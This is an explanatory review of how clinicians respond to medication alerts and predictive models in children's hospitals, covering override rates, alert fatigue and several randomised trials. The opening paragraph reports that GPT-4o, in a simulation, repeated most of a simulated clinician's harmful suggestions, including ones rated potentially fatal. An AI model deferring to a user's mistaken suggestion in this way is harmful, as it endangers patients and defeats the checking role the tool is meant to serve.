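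The drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, which was also the model in the Pakistan trial and the top scorer in Turin. It was between 1.7 and 4.4 points for versions of GPT-5 set to reason for longer, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro had no drop. GPT-4o also repeated most of the simulated clinician's harmful suggested next steps, including 77.8% of those that expert raters thought could lead to death. The cases were not specifically paediatric, and no real doctors took part.

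Suppose a tired toddler with a cough has an infection of the heart muscle. The doctor types the findings into a chatbot and adds "probably a simple virus". If the chatbot returns a list of respiratory viruses, she will feel that she has checked her diagnosis and send the child home more confidently. The reliance rates exclude this case because she and the AI made the same mistake, even though her message may have caused the AI's error. Researchers could detect this problem by saving what each doctor types and running the case through the model again without the doctor's opinion.

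## Why are so many medication alerts in children's hospitals overridden?

Most medication alerts in children's hospitals come from software that follows fixed rules, not from models that learned from data. A warning appears if a doctor orders more of a drug than the stored limit for a child of that age and weight. These systems are relevant to the study of AI advice because they provide the longest record of paediatric clinicians overriding software. Alerts from learned models, such as those that warn of sepsis, are much newer.

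Even some new systems with "intelligent" in their names work this way. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a children's hospital in Shanghai. Its 400,000 entries on 1,030 drugs come from reference books and databases, and two senior pharmacists had to approve each drug's entries.

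An alert usually interrupts the prescriber between writing an order and signing it. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, for example, a doctor who saw an alert could change the order, remove it, or choose a reason for going ahead. One button overrode every alert on the screen at once.

### Override rates since 2006

In one of the early counts of overrides, *Characteristics of clinical decision support alert overrides in an electronic prescribing system* (Jani, Barber and Wong, 2011), researchers at a London children's hospital examined a year of prescribing. The software recorded 16,182 conflicts but showed prescribers only 3,507 of them, and prescribers still overrode 89% of the warnings they saw. They accepted allergy warnings most often and warnings about duplicate drugs least often.

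In *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) analysed a much larger set of alerts, 562,799 from Cincinnati in 2013 and 2014. They counted it as a response whenever the prescriber changed or cancelled the order.

| Type of alert | Alerts shown | Prescriber changed or cancelled the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 269,071 | 12.6% |
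| Interaction between drugs | 157,772 | 16.6% |
| Allergy | 90,443 | 7.0% |

Overall, about 87% of these alerts led to no change. Allergy warnings got the best response in London and the worst in Cincinnati, which suggests that the local rules matter more than the type of danger.

*Decision Support Alerts for Medication Ordering in a Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Del Beccaro, Villanueva and colleagues, 2010) tracked how often alerts appeared at a Seattle hospital, rather than how often prescribers overrode them. Between April 2006 and October 2008, the hospital cut the share of medication orders that set off a dose alert from 23.9% to 7.4%, and the share that set off an interaction alert from 13.5% to 4.8%. Reported medication errors did not increase, which is mildly reassuring, but reporting was voluntary and doctors can't report mistakes they don't notice.

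Few recent override rates are available for paediatric care. The clearest is a 91% dismissal rate from Philadelphia in 2026, but it covers a single alert that the hospital soon withdrew. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, also from 2026, still cites override rates above 90% for patients in general. So the London figure from 2011 doesn't look out of date.

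Prescribers in London overrode duplicate-drug warnings more than any other kind, but newer paediatric evidence gives a reason not to dismiss them. *High-risk medicines and technology-related prescribing errors in 2 pediatric hospitals* (2026) examined 7,014 orders for high-risk medicines, such as insulin and anticoagulants, written in 2020. One order in five contained an error, and the design of the ordering software contributed to 23.8% of the errors. Almost half of those technology-related errors were duplicate drugs.

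### Do more alerts make prescribers respond less?

Prescribers in Cincinnati responded to the largest share of alerts on days when they saw 49 of them, according to a curve fitted by Dexheimer and colleagues. At that peak they acted on about 38% of alerts, roughly three times the overall rate. The researchers had expected prescribers to respond less on days when they saw more alerts, in line with alert fatigue, the usual explanation for high override rates.

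Forty-nine alerts a day is not necessarily a good target, because prescribers who see that many may write orders that set off more useful warnings, or may depend more on the software. When several warnings appear together, cancelling the order can also count as a response to all of them, although most ordering sessions in Cincinnati involved a single order.

Other results from Cincinnati also fit poorly with the idea that prescribers override alerts simply because they see so many. Residents responded to alerts at a fairly constant rate from the start of their residency, but that rate should have fallen if exposure alone wore them down. The hospital's software showed an average of 460 alerts on Saturdays and 1,114 on Fridays, yet the odds that a prescriber would act on one were 15% lower on Saturdays.

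Time of day seemed to matter more. Prescribers changed orders most often around midnight and least often at 7 a.m., though the paper's summary puts the peak at 2 a.m., so the exact hour is uncertain. Dexheimer and colleagues suggest that the morning low may be due to rounds, when doctors write many orders at once under time pressure.

Outside paediatrics, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined three years of warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers who saw 20 or fewer of these alerts overrode 70% of them, while those who saw more overrode 90.5%, which is the pattern that alert fatigue predicts.

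More alerts may lead doctors to override more often, but overriding can also produce more alerts. A doctor who overrides a kidney warning and renews the prescription every few months will keep seeing it, while one who heeds it and switches drugs may never see it again for that patient.

Dexheimer and colleagues distinguish two causes of alert fatigue: overload and desensitisation. Overload comes from having too much to read at once, while desensitisation comes from learning that the warnings are usually pointless, so it could affect someone who sees only two a day. How much desensitisation to expect in a children's hospital depends on how many of its warnings are pointless.

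### One month of orders in Ohio

The best evidence on that comes from Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, where pharmacy researchers checked the inpatient orders from July 2011. Stultz and Nahata (2013), in *Appropriateness of commercially available and partially customized medication dosing alerts*, found that 1,935 of 47,181 orders set off dosing alerts. They compared each of those orders with the child's medical record, a standard paediatric dosing reference and the hospital's own recommendations.

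| What the review found | Share of orders with alerts |
|---|---|
| Dose within the standard reference | 28.2% |
| Dose outside the reference but justifiable for that child | 58.0% |
| No recommended dose available | 5.8% |
| Wrong dose | 8.0% |

Stultz and Nahata judged that an alert was warranted for the orders in the last two rows (13.8%) but not for the other 86.2%. Newborns, infants and children aged 2 to 5 had especially high proportions of unwarranted alerts. The 1,935 orders that set off alerts produced 3,774 of them, so prescribers saw an average of nearly two per order.

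A second paper on the same month asks how many wrong doses the software caught. Stultz, Porter and Nahata (2014), in *Sensitivity and specificity of dosing alerts for dosing errors*, identified 257 dosing errors, including those with no alert. Their percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 155 | 102 | 257 |
| No dosing error | 1,780 | 45,144 | 46,924 |
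| Total | 1,935 | 45,246 | 47,181 |

In the top row, 155 of 257 real errors set off an alert, so the software's sensitivity was 60.3%. In the first column, 155 of 1,935 alerted orders contained a real error, so its positive predictive value was 8.0%. The 102 errors in the second column set off no alert, so they never appear in an override log.

Those 102 errors are also relevant to reliance, because a prescriber may take the absence of an alert as approval, as the medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment seem to have done. The Ohio papers don't establish whether doctors there did the same, but they could have done so with the four in ten errors that triggered no alert.

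Most of the alerts were false alarms, but they were still informative. An order with an alert was some 35 times as likely to contain an error as one without (8% compared with about 0.2%). A prescriber who ignores every alert will miss useful warnings, but one who checks each alert thoroughly will find nothing wrong about 11 times out of 12.

#### How one gap causes both problems

In Ohio, the software missed errors most often because it had no separate dose ranges for different illnesses. In an example from Shanghai, the usual dose of the antibiotic meropenem for sepsis is 20 mg per kilogram every eight hours, but a child with bacterial meningitis needs 40 mg. If a hospital's software stores only one range for the drug, with an upper limit of 20 mg, the correct dose for meningitis sets off a false alarm. Widening the range to 20 to 40 mg prevents that alarm, but a child with meningitis can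 then get half the necessary dose without any alert.

Changing the dose limit to reduce false warnings means missing more real overdoses, and vice versa. The software needs to use the child's diagnosis, which the Shanghai system retrieves from the child's record. In Cincinnati, the medication rules applied across the whole hospital, so cancer specialists often saw overdose warnings for doses that were normal in their field.

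Nationwide had adapted some commercial rules to its own practice, which raised sensitivity from 54.1% to 60.3%. Alerts from the adapted rules were warranted more often than the others (19.7% compared with 12.8%), but about four in five were still unwarranted.

### What a 90% override rate can hide

Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are warranted, meaning here that the order really is wrong. A perfect prescriber heeds those 10 and overrides the other 90. Two other prescribers could have exactly the same override rate:

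| | Perfect | Clicks at random | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of unwarranted alerts (out of 90) | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| Overrides of warranted alerts (out of 10) | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct orders changed needlessly | 0 | 9 | 10 |

A 90% override rate can therefore be ideal, or it can hide ten missed errors. More generally, if *r* is the share of alerts that prescribers override and *w* is the share that are warranted, the share of alerts that are missed errors, *m*, must lie between two limits:

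$$\max(0,\ r+w-1)\ \le\ m\ \le\ \min(r,\ w)$$

The Cincinnati figures show how wide that range can be. Prescribers there acted on 12.6% of dose alerts. If 13.8% of those alerts were warranted, as in Ohio's other big children's hospital, a perfect prescriber would have had almost the same override rate as the real ones. But the number of warranted dose alerts that they overrode could be anything from about 3,200 to about 37,000. (The comparison is rough, because the Nationwide percentage counts orders and the Cincinnati one counts alerts.)

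Only a review of individual overrides can narrow this range. A pharmacist checks the child's weight, diagnosis and test results in the chart and decides whether the prescriber was right to go ahead. In the invented example, the pharmacist would find no errors among the perfect prescriber's overrides and ten among the worst prescriber's.

The share of overrides that were appropriate, which reviews usually report, can still mislead, because even the worst possible prescriber in the table scores 89%. The share of warranted alerts that the prescriber overrode is more useful, since it is 100% for the worst prescriber and zero for the perfect one. Reviewers should also look at the alerts that prescribers obeyed, since some may have led them to change a correct dose.

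The two reliance rates apply unusually well to dose alerts because the order that triggers an alert is the prescriber's first answer, and the alert always conflicts with it.

The Ohio prescribers overrode alerts on all 1,935 orders, including the 155 with wrong doses, so their rate of correcting mistakes was 0% and their rate of keeping right answers was 100%. The 100% override rate is probably too high, because orders that doctors abandoned after a warning may not have been counted. If so, the share of useful alerts was also higher than 8%, since the abandoned orders probably included more errors.

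When a prescriber overrode an alert, the child did not always receive the wrong dose. Stultz and colleagues found that about 63 of the 155 errors with alerts (40.6%) reached the patient. Someone, perhaps a pharmacist or nurse, presumably caught most of the others. The Shanghai system requires this second check for its middle level of warning. The doctor must give a reason for the override, and a pharmacist then approves the order or sends it back before the child gets the drug. The share of prescriptions that triggered this level of warning fell after the system was introduced and settled near 3.7%. Doctors may have learned to prescribe better, but pharmacists were also revising the rules, which could also explain the fall.

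Studies of other patients confirm that the override rate is a poor guide to quality. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 82% and 96.8% of dose alerts. Reviewers judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In the study of kidney warnings, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts, a lower rate than any published for a children's hospital, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of the overrides they examined appropriate.

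Whether an override was appropriate also matters for machine-learning models. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, describes models that predict how physicians will respond to alerts, to make the alerts more relevant. A model trained this way on the Ohio orders would have learned that every dosing alert was safe to hide, including the 155 that flagged real errors.

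### More than 100 overrides for one child

A case at Stanford's children's hospital shows how a long run of reasonable overrides can lead to a bad one. *A clinical case of electronic health record drug alert fatigue* (Carspecken, Sharek and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year-old boy in intensive care whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. He needed furosemide and chlorothiazide, which remove excess fluid from the body and are chemically related to those antibiotics.

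The software repeatedly warned of a possible cross-reaction, and staff overrode more than 100 of these alerts in a month, according to HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue*. They had good reason to continue, since the boy needed the drugs and the alerts were, according to Carspecken and colleagues, "non-evidence-based".

Then his condition worsened, and the doctors began to suspect a true allergic reaction. They added furosemide itself to his list of allergies. A furosemide alert now reflected the team's suspicion, but it would have looked much like the hundred that staff had rightly dismissed. They overrode it, and the boy kept receiving the drug overnight.

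He later turned out not to be allergic to sulfonamide medicines. He died after a fungal pneumonia led to respiratory failure and septic shock. Carspecken and colleagues do not attribute his death to the alerts and stress that many factors complicated his illness, but they argue that the extra furosemide made his worsening rash harder to evaluate.

The last overrides were mistakes given what the team believed that night, because the doctors had just decided that he should not have the drug. A reviewer who scores overrides only by their outcome would miss this, and might count even these as appropriate because the allergy wasn't real. The hospital later worked with its software vendor to change the allergy alerts.

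This case shows how repeated alerts for a single patient can lead to desensitisation, which a hospital-wide average would hide. One case can't show how often this happens.

### An alert that failed in Philadelphia

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had committees to approve alerts and software to analyse them, but it still launched an alert that it had to remove within 10 days. Ferro, Tobias and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* that the alert appeared 1,866 times in five days, or about 373 times a day. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time. They complained that it disrupted their work, and some suspected a malfunction.

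The problem could not have been identified from the dismissal rate alone, because prescribers in London dismissed nearly the same share of alerts throughout a year of ordinary service. The failure in Philadelphia was easier to see because there were so many alerts and staff complained about them. An alert with the same dismissal rate that appeared only five times a day might have stayed in place for years.

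Ferro and colleagues traced the failure to gaps in testing, committee review, monitoring and the involvement of the alert's users. A formative usability test is meant to expose most of these gaps. A clinician trying a prototype during a simulated shift would probably have noticed that the alert kept interrupting.

### Calculating the dose instead of questioning it

Software can also help before the prescriber writes an order. *Impact of a clinical decision support system on pediatric drug dose prescribing* (Higi, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) tested PEDeDose, a Swiss dosing database with a built-in calculator. In a simulation, 52 physicians and pharmacists each calculated doses for 18 fictional children. They used PEDeDose with its calculator for six cases, PEDeDose with a pocket calculator for six, and official product information with a pocket calculator for six.

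The odds of an error were about 12 times as high with the product information as with the full software, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 50 times. Participants also finished 45% faster with the full software. But the database didn't substantially reduce errors when people did the arithmetic on a pocket calculator, so most of the benefit seems to have come from automating the calculation.

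This is strong evidence that people make fewer arithmetic mistakes with a calculator designed for the job, but it does little to predict what they would do if the software were wrong. The researchers counted a dose as correct if it matched the source participants were told to use, so the database could not give wrong advice in this trial. They also chose only drugs with an approved dose for children, which excluded the off-label prescribing that causes many problems with alerts. At least four of the six researchers worked for the company that makes PEDeDose.

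A calculator also carries a different risk from an alert. Doctors who see an alert may defend the dose they have already chosen. With a calculator, they start from the software's number, so if the weight is entered wrongly, they could order the wrong dose without noticing. Higi and colleagues checked the calculator's logs for wrong inputs when participants made errors with it, which is a sensible way to look for this problem.

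### Do clinicians' reasons match what they do?

*Clinician Perspectives on Decision Support and AI-based Decision Support* (2024) reports interviews with 20 physicians, nurse practitioners and nurses in one American paediatric emergency department. Most saw possible benefits in AI-based support, such as summarising a child's data, but they were less willing to trust it to interpret data accurately or account for the nuances of caring for children. They also worried that its recommendations could conflict with their autonomy. Some had no clear definition of decision support or AI, and the interviews covered such tools in general, not only medication alerts.

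The Ohio review supports the complaint that alerts don't account for differences between patients. In 58% of orders with alerts, the dose was outside the standard reference but justifiable for that child.

Evidence that doctors override alerts to protect their autonomy is harder to find in the logs. If they did, we might expect senior doctors to override more often than residents or nurses, but Dexheimer and colleagues found that a person's role made no difference. This is weak evidence against that motive, because a resident may be entering a dose that a senior doctor chose.

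Prescribers in Cincinnati were least responsive to alerts at seven in the morning, which neither nuance nor autonomy easily explains. The orders written on rounds may be more routine, and so more often correct. Time pressure is at least as likely an explanation. People may not mention it in an interview because they don't notice its effect or because they are embarrassed to say they ignored a safety warning when they were in a hurry.

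Prescribers often record no reason when they override an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined 4.4 million alerts for patients of all ages in two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, which is unsurprising given that inpatient prescribing produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared clinicians' stated intentions with medical records in American primary care, again without a focus on children. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate. In 121 of those 338, the clinician had said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed this monitoring in only 43 cases (35.5%). Clinicians may have monitored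 some of the other patients without recording it, but a hospital can't treat an override reason such as "will monitor" as proof that the monitoring took place.

Watching prescribers at work avoids some of these problems. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers responding to 199 alerts on three adult cardiology wards in England, then interviewed them (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). The prescribers overrode 69% of the alerts, a lower rate than in the children's hospitals, though being watched may have made them more careful. Researchers could use the same method in a children's hospital to test the explanation from Cincinnati, by comparing a doctor's account of an override on the morning round with the child's chart and the number of orders still waiting on the screen.

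## What do clinicians do when a predictive model runs in a children's hospital?

A predictive model forecasts problems such as septic shock, a blood clot or kidney damage and prompts staff to act early, whereas a dose alert concerns an order that a doctor has just written. In the American children's hospitals that ran randomised trials of predictive models, clinicians mostly acted as they would have without them, often for good reasons. Paediatric studies from hospitals in Qatar and Michigan also report on sepsis alerts, but those alerts used fixed rules rather than learned models.

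### A septic-shock alert in four emergency departments

In septic shock, an infection disrupts the circulation so badly that organs begin to fail. Children often keep their blood pressure up until late in the illness, so a doctor who waits for it to fall loses valuable time. Researchers in Colorado built two models to identify children at high risk before their blood pressure falls. One uses the data in the hospital record when the child arrives, and the other uses the data available two hours later. They focused on those two hours because the chance of using life-saving treatment falls afterwards, according to CU Anschutz's *Septic Shock in Children*.

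*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial of these models in four paediatric emergency departments from March 2022 to March 2023. No department had the alert for the first ten weeks. One department then switched it on at the start of each following ten-week period, so all four had it in the fifth. The researchers randomised departments, not patients, so doctors were less likely to apply what they learned from one child's alert to a child in the control group. But more of the later patients had the alert, so the analysis has to separate its effect from other changes during the year, such as a busy winter.

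According to trials.co's *Implementation Trial of Predictive Modeling to Enhance Diagnosis and Improve Treatment*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the software calculated a child's risk only after a clinician had suspected sepsis and begun an evaluation. The researchers set this restriction to limit alert fatigue and antibiotic overuse. If the risk was high, the alert notified staff and prompted them to follow the hospital's standard care for septic shock, which included close monitoring, full laboratory tests for organ damage and immediate involvement of a senior emergency physician.

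The main outcome was whether a child with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and a rapid dose of intravenous fluid within an hour. This happened in 39.0% of 979 visits with the alert switched on and 38.9% of 352 visits without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.88. Given the control group's 38.9%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 28% to 54% with the alert, so the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm. The alert also made no clear difference to how quickly children received antibiotics or how many went into shock.

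The trial's abstract does not report how often the alert appeared or how often clinicians agreed with it and acted. The registry entry does not list agreement or dismissal among the planned outcomes. Leipzig's live study of fracture software had the same gap.

The abstract describes the support as alerting "infrequently", but the researchers measured the outcome in every child with suspected sepsis. If the alert appeared for one child in ten and raised the share treated within an hour by 20 percentage points among those children, the overall rate would rise by only 2 points, from 39% to 41%. A trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect that increase.

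Clinicians told the researchers that they found the support valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), two of the investigators, Lalit Bajaj and Halden Scott, say that staff saw it as a safety net against a catastrophic miss. However, the alert ran only after a doctor had started a sepsis evaluation, so it could not have helped if the doctor mistook sepsis in a feverish toddler for an ordinary virus and never started one.

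### Three ways to get no effect

A predictive model can fail to change care because it misses the children who need help, because clinicians override it, or because clinicians have already acted. A simple formula shows how these combine. Let *n* be the number of children who need early treatment, *s* the share of them the model flags, *a* the share of flagged children whom clinicians are already treating, and *f* the share of the remaining alerts that clinicians follow. Then

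$$\text{extra children treated early} = n \times s \times (1-a) \times f$$

The next table applies the formula to invented hospitals, each with 100 children who need early treatment.

| Hospital | Flagged by the model | Already being treated when flagged | Remaining alerts followed | Extra children treated early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 80% | 20% | 80% | 51 |
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 80% | 6 |
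| Clinicians override | 80% | 20% | 10% | 6 |
| Clinicians already acted | 80% | 90% | 80% | 6 |

If a trial reports only the last column, readers can't tell the three disappointing hospitals apart. The first needs a better model, the second needs to find out why staff refuse good advice, and the third may not need the model at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the model's accuracy in patients whose doctors never saw its output, a log of accepted and refused advice, and a record of when treatment began relative to the alert.

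In Colorado, the most likely explanation is that clinicians had already acted. The alert ran only after they had begun to evaluate a child for sepsis, and opening the sepsis order set also started the one-hour clock for the main outcome, so the alert could not make a doctor suspect sepsis sooner. Bajaj and Scott also point out that the four departments had spent ten years improving their sepsis care. They suggest that a similar tool might do more in hospitals without that history or without good triage, which is plausible but untested. Without counts of alerts and responses, we can't rule out that the model was weak or that clinicians often overrode it.

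### A blood-clot model whose advice doctors usually refused

A trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital in Tennessee counted refusals. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicts which children will develop a blood clot in a vein during a hospital stay. The model updated each child's risk daily from the hospital record. The researchers randomised admissions and analysed 17,427 of them.

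In the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) reviewed a child's record when the model predicted a risk of 2.5% or more. If the child was suitable for a preventive blood thinner, the haematologist recommended it to the treating team in person or by phone. The team never saw the risk score and was accepting or refusing a colleague's advice, so the study is an imperfect guide to how doctors would treat the same recommendation on a screen.

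The treating teams followed 74 of 287 recommendations (25.8%), and Walker and colleagues emphasise their "substantial reluctance". Clots developed in 77 hospital stays in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 in the control group (0.7%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The model predicted clots fairly well. Its C statistic (also called the "area under the curve") was 0.80, which means that if one child who developed a clot and one who didn't were picked at random, the model would give the first a higher risk about 80% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.50. In the control group, the model flagged 50 of the 58 stays in which a clot developed.

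A breakdown of the flagged children shows that refusals can explain only a small part of the null result. The last row is the paper's totals minus the other intervention rows.

| Flagged children | Hospital stays | Stays with a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 932 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Intervention, advice followed | 74 | 7 (9.5%) |
| Intervention, advice refused | 213 | 9 (4.2%) |
| Intervention, no recommendation made | 687 | 55 (8.0%) |

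Only nine clots developed after a treating team refused a recommendation to give the drug. If the teams had accepted every recommendation and the drug had worked perfectly, it would have prevented those nine clots and the seven in children whose teams followed the advice. The intervention group would still have had 61 clots, three more than the control group. Most of the clots developed during the 687 stays in which the model flagged a child but nobody recommended the drug. In 203 of those stays, the haematologist judged the child unsuitable, for instance because of a high risk of bleeding or extensive surgery ahead. In the other 484, no haematologist reviewed the child, because the reviewers didn't work at weekends or on holidays. So the largest drop-off came between the model flagging a child and the treating team receiving a recommendation, a step that the simple formula leaves out.

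It is harder to say whether the 213 refusals were appropriate, because outcomes are a poor test of advice about a small risk. No clot developed in 204 of these cases (about 96%), but 39 of every 40 children flagged right at the 2.5% threshold would stay free of clots even if the model were perfectly calibrated and the advice sensible.

The teams' reasons for refusing the advice included that the child was about to go home, or that a central line (a long tube in a large vein, which can cause clots) would probably come out within a day. Both reduce the value of preventive treatment, and a haematologist reading the record in the morning might not have known about them. The clot rate was lower after refusals, which may mean that teams accepted the advice for the children who most needed it, but with only 16 clots in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

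Some of the reluctance may have come from fear of bleeding. Among the 74 children who received the drug on the haematologist's advice, Walker and colleagues recorded three minor bleeds and no major ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but a complication that affects one child in 100 would be absent from nearly half of groups this size.

### Sepsis alerts that deserved rejection

At a hospital in Qatar, the problem was the sepsis alert itself, which flagged far more children than staff managed as having sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,922 admissions of children up to 14 years old in 2019. The software alerted a nurse when vital signs and laboratory results crossed fixed limits. It did so at admission for 659 children (34.3%), and staff formally managed 54 of them (8.2%) as having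 sepsis.

The paper gives these counts for the alert and for sepsis as its criteria defined it:

| | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 64 | 595 | 659 |
| No alert | 156 | 1,107 | 1,263 |

Children without an alert were slightly more likely to meet the criteria (12.4%) than children with one (9.7%). Mustafa and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.49, which is no better than chance. They seem to have swapped some labels, because the 9.7% they give as the alert's sensitivity is the share of alerts that were correct. The sensitivity calculated from the counts is 29.1% (64 of 220). With the labels corrected, the area under the curve is about 0.47, which is still no better than chance.

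The alert's limits may help to explain why it failed. The paper lists a single set for all ages, in which a heart rate below 90 or a breathing rate below 25 counts as abnormal. Those limits suit a baby, but a healthy ten-year-old at rest might have a pulse of 80 and take 18 breaths a minute. If the software used the same limits for all ages, those normal readings would have met two of the three criteria needed for an alert.

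Rejecting such alerts is good judgement. A manager who looked only at the override log, and saw that staff had declined to treat about 92% of the flagged children as septic, might order more training. That would teach nurses and doctors to follow a signal that contained no useful information.

Staff may still have missed sepsis in some flagged children. Of the flagged children, 64 met the criteria but staff formally managed only 54 as having sepsis, so at least ten who met the criteria were not managed that way. Some flagged children also received part of the usual care. About 80% had blood cultures and a third had intravenous fluids, so children who were not formally managed as having sepsis may still have been investigated.

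#### Late and repeated alerts in Michigan

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) examined a three-step system in the paediatric intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. The software added up points for abnormal vital signs. At 32 points, it prompted the bedside nurse to answer seven questions about the child. If the nurse's answers reached a set score, the system paged a doctor or nurse practitioner, and the team met at the bedside.

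| | Winter 2019–20 | Winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 895 | 925 |
| Repeats of an earlier alert | 54% | 51% |
| Nurse screens completed | 503 | 532 |
| Screens that led to a bedside meeting | 40 | 12 |

The design produced many of the repeats. A nurse who was too busy to answer could choose "I need more time", which silenced the alert for 20 minutes. It then came back and counted as another alert. Routine breathing treatments set off another 12% to 15%. In one case, a respiratory therapist had confirmed a heart rate of 531 in the record while a vibrating vest was shaking the child's chest, so any nurse in the room could see why the reading was wrong.

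Even correct alerts often came late. Of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey (fewer than half of those invited), 32 (82%) said the main barrier was that the bedside meeting usually happened after the team had recognised sepsis and started treatment. The nurse's screen had no option for "already treating sepsis", so a log of the answers would not have separated wrong alerts from correct ones that came too late to be useful.

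Staff still saw some value in the meetings. Seventeen of the 39 said the meeting led to changes in care even though the alert had come late, and 72% of the nurses who responded thought the meetings benefited patients. For example, a team that has already given antibiotics may find at the bedside meeting that the child needs more fluid. These responses are opinions, and the review had no comparison group to show whether children did better.

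Alerts of this kind are difficult to use in intensive care because so many of the children there have abnormal vital signs for other reasons. Rattan and colleagues report preliminary figures from another paediatric intensive care unit, where a rule-based sepsis alert appeared 1,736 times in 2024, during 34.2% of admissions. All six patients whose sepsis the hospital had to report to the state had an alert, but there were about 290 alerts for each of these cases. The researchers plan to count how many alerts led, within three hours, to a new culture, a change of antibiotics, more fluid or drugs to support blood pressure. This would show more about clinicians' responses than a count of dismissals.

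### The kidney-injury prompt that changed testing

An earlier trial at Vanderbilt had a clearer effect on what clinicians did. Vanderbilt Health's *A Tool for Early Detection of AKI in Children* (2021) describes the trial, which included over 12,000 inpatients aged 28 days to 21 years. It tested a tool for predicting acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors detect with a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. For half of the patients, the record system suggested a creatinine test if the calculated risk was above 50% and nobody had ordered one within 24 hours.

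In intensive care, clinicians tested 69% of high-risk children with the prompt and 60.5% without it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes this difference of 8.5 percentage points as a 9% increase. Without the prompt, 39.5% of high-risk children would have gone untested, and even in this successful case it led clinicians to test only about one in five of them.

Three features of the prompt probably helped. It did not appear if someone had already ordered the test, which removed most of the alerts that would have come too late. It appeared while the clinician was entering orders, when adding one more took a few seconds. It also prompted clinicians to order a blood test, which carries much less risk than a blood thinner. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025), a review of adult sepsis care, likewise found that some staff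 valued predictions more when they came with a specific action.

On the ordinary wards, where kidney injury is much rarer, the same prompt had no effect. Sara Van Driest, who led the study, concluded that it "only contributed to alert fatigue" there. The trial doesn't show whether ward staff were right to disregard it. They might have known that a child's risk was lower than the model calculated, or dismissed useful advice.

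The aim was to reduce the severity of kidney injury, and more testing helps a child only if the result arrives in time for someone to stop a harmful drug or correct dehydration. The trial assigned patients by whether their medical record number was odd or even, so the same clinicians treated both groups. If the prompts led them to consider kidney injury in every patient, the comparison would understate the prompts' effect.

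### Can staff tell when a score is wrong?

None of these hospital studies shows how well staff spot a predictive model's individual mistakes. The closest evidence involving children comes from social work. Child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a model's risk score, from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports to investigate. After the launch, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

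Researchers call this a natural experiment because the errors arose by accident in real work. Staff had no reason to suspect a test. It is good evidence that people with their own information about a case can detect some bad advice without being warned. A hotline worker had the caller's account and the family's records, and a nurse can see the child, so she would know that a heart rate of 531 came from a vest.

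The result applies only partly to hospitals. Wrong inputs may be easier to notice than a model's failure on an unusual disease, where every input is correct but the conclusion is wrong. Hotline staff also make a different kind of decision, with different time pressure and consequences, from a doctor treating a child who may be going into shock. Staff who follow wrong scores less often may still miss some of them. The corrected score is also only the model's estimate from correct inputs, so a worker who departed from the wrong score did not necessarily make the right decision for the child.

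### Language-model assistants on the wards

Seattle Children's Hospital has built a language-model assistant for its clinicians, called Pathway Assistant. It answers questions from thousands of pages of the hospital's clinical pathways, which are step-by-step plans for treating particular conditions. In an interview reported by Becker's Hospital Review, Zafar Chaudry, the hospital's chief digital officer, says 50 physicians each spent roughly 100 hours building, testing and refining it. The same physicians check new pathways as the hospital adds them.

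Chaudry calls the tool successful, but the article gives no figures on how often clinicians use it, follow its answers or override them. His description suggests that new and experienced doctors will rely on it differently. A new doctor enters a child's age, weight and symptoms, and the tool guides the doctor through the pathway. An experienced doctor uses it as a "phone a friend" to check a plan.

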